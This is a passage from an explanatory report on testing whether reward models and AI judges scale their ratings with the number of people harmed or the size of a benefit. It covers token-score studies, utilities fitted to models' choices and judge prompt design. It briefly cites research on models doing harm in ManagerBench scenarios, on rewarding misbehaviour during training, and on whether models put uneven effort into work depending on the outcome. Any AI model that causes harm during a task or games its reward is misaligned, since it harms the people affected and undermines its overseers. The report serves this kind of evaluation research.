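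This is a good reason for developers who use AI-generated preference labels not to collect severity scores one answer at a time without testing them first. Showing the judge several errors at once may help. But the experiment doesn't show that a judge would respond proportionally to the number of people harmed. The models rated feelings about small sums of money, and the largest sum was only 60 times the smallest. If a judge rated harm to 1,000 people at 50, a proportional rating for harm to one person would be 0.05, which a judge that answers in whole numbers couldn't give.

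A model's ratings can be nearly proportional to size within each prompt but use a different unit from one prompt to the next. A model that spreads its ratings over the whole scale might give £12 the top rating when it is the largest sum in the list, but a much lower one when the list also contains £1,000. Severity scores from separate batches could differ in the same way. Including the same few reference errors in every batch would let the developer detect this and adjust the scores.

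### Good words, bad words and delayed rewards

A scorer may distinguish between good outcomes better than between bad ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then compared the scores with standard ratings of how positive or negative each word is. In eight of the ten models, scores changed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones.

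When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the average pattern reversed, although only five models individually showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which answer is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to harmful answers. They didn't retrain any models to test this, and the emotional tone of a word is different from the number of people an event affects. Still, a developer should run the scope test on benefits as well as harms, since a reward model could pass on one and fail on the other.

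The reward models also gave common words higher scores, which is another reason to include a control with irrelevant numbers. On the original question, the variance of the scores ranged from below 0.001 in one model to 12 in another, so whether a margin of 2 is large depends on the reward model.

A test based on choices can miss a model's sensitivity to size if the model picks the same option nearly every time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, most models' choices barely changed as the later sum rose from $100,000 to $500,000. GPT-5.4 was a clear exception, choosing the later sum 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000.

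Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the size of the reward has little effect. That seems too strong for these prompts, because many models' choices could hardly shift any further. Qwen3-4B, for example, already chose $100,000 on 97% of trials. Later sums of $25,000 or $40,000 would have been more informative if they had brought its choices closer to an even split. The order of the options had a much clearer effect on some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later sum when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first.

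There is also some evidence that models respond to severity. In *ManagerBench*, models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more harmful, though many still did poorly on those scenarios. But the scenarios differed in the kind of harm, a difference that is easier to notice than a change in the number of victims.

### Utilities fitted to models' choices

Another way to measure how a language model values size is to ask it for many choices between outcomes and fit a number, called a *utility*, to each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues assume that each utility has an average μ and a random spread σ, so that:

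P(choosing X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role here as the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. The utilities, like reward margins, are therefore measured relative to noise. When Mazeika and colleagues varied a quantity, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method with seven models, fitting separate sets of utilities for animals, nationalities, religious groups and policies.

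| Model | Lives saved | Fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 or 1,000 Christians | −2.57 and +2.49 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1 or 60 humans, in the animal set | +2.17 and +2.69 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1, 2 or 60 cockroaches | −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94 |

Zhou and Ackerman fixed the average utility in each set at zero, so an outcome's sign depends on what else is in the set. For MiMo, saving one human had a utility of +2.17 in the animal set, while saving one Christian had −2.15 in the religious set. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean that a model would rather let someone die. Ratios such as 2.69 to 2.17 are also meaningless, and one can't calculate an elasticity from these numbers.

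Differences within a set are more useful, because moving the zero point doesn't affect them. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving a second cockroach added 0.36, and saving another 58 added only 0.19. If every cockroach counted equally, the second step would be 58 times as large as the first. On a logarithmic curve, it would be about five times as large. It was actually about half as large as the first, so the response in this example was even flatter than logarithmic, though cockroaches are not a typical case.

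The models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. For a typical model and group, the rank correlation between the number saved and the utility was above 0.999. A test that checked only the order would have missed the flattening.

The fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but they did not predict how well the models wrote. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models directly to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in quality.

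Utilities from one kind of question may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in another task. A developer should run the scope test on the judge's actual task, with the same prompt and output format, instead of separately asking the judge how many lives it would save.

### Finding where size was lost

If a reward model fails the test, the cause could be its training labels, the loss function or the network itself. The developer can separate some of these causes by giving the test cases to the original raters. Suppose the raters' strength labels rise with the number of families at an elasticity of 0.3, and the reward model's margins rise with those labels at an elasticity of 0.2. The overall elasticity is the product, 0.06, as in the worked example. It would rise to 0.3 with perfect training on the same labels, but only to 0.2 with perfect labels and the same training.

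| Possible source | What to do | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Ask the raters to label the scope-test cases | The labels barely rise with size |
| Loss function | Retrain the same network on the same labels with a regression loss | The margins follow the labels more closely |
| Reward model | Train it by regression on artificial labels proportional to size | Margins on new cases stay flat |
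| AI judge's prompt | Keep the judge but change the scale or show several cases together | The ratings rise more steeply |

The audit of human labels can show whether the problem also appears in ordinary pairs. Randomly reversed labels also shrink margins, and an accuracy check is likely to miss the reversals. A stronger correlation between an answer's length and its score can help reveal them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs raised this correlation from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model that strongly favours long answers may therefore have learned from noisy labels, although raters who prefer long answers would produce the same pattern.

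A developer testing the loss function has to keep the data and the base model fixed, as Afsharrad and colleagues did. If a regression loss makes the margins follow the labels, the original loss was discarding information. If it doesn't, the developer can use artificial labels with a known relation to size to check whether the network can learn that relation.

When margins stay flat even with artificial labels, the network may not represent the number, or its final layer may not be using it. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear models, called *probes*, to predict utilities from a language model's internal activity. A developer could likewise train a probe to predict the number of families from the reward model's activity. If the probe works on new cases, the network does represent the number, and changing only the final layer might be enough to use it. More varied training examples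 may also help. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) found that adding examples with graded severity was the main reason its model got better at ordering answers by how badly they broke safety rules. But most of the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and the test measured only whether the model ordered each pair correctly.

The prompt is the easiest part of an AI judge to check. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of rewarding misbehaviour during training, used a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 covered answers that enable "violence or large-scale harm", and 5 meant "catastrophic". A judge that followed this prompt perfectly could give a 4 both to an answer that enables one assault and to one that enables hundreds. The short scale also limits the elasticity, as it does for human grades. Over a thousandfold increase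 in harm, the elasticity can be at most 0.23.

The developer can replace that scale with an open-ended number given relative to a reference error, then run the scope test again. If the ratings still don't rise with the number of people, the developer can leave that number out of the prompt and multiply the rating by it afterwards, as with human raters.
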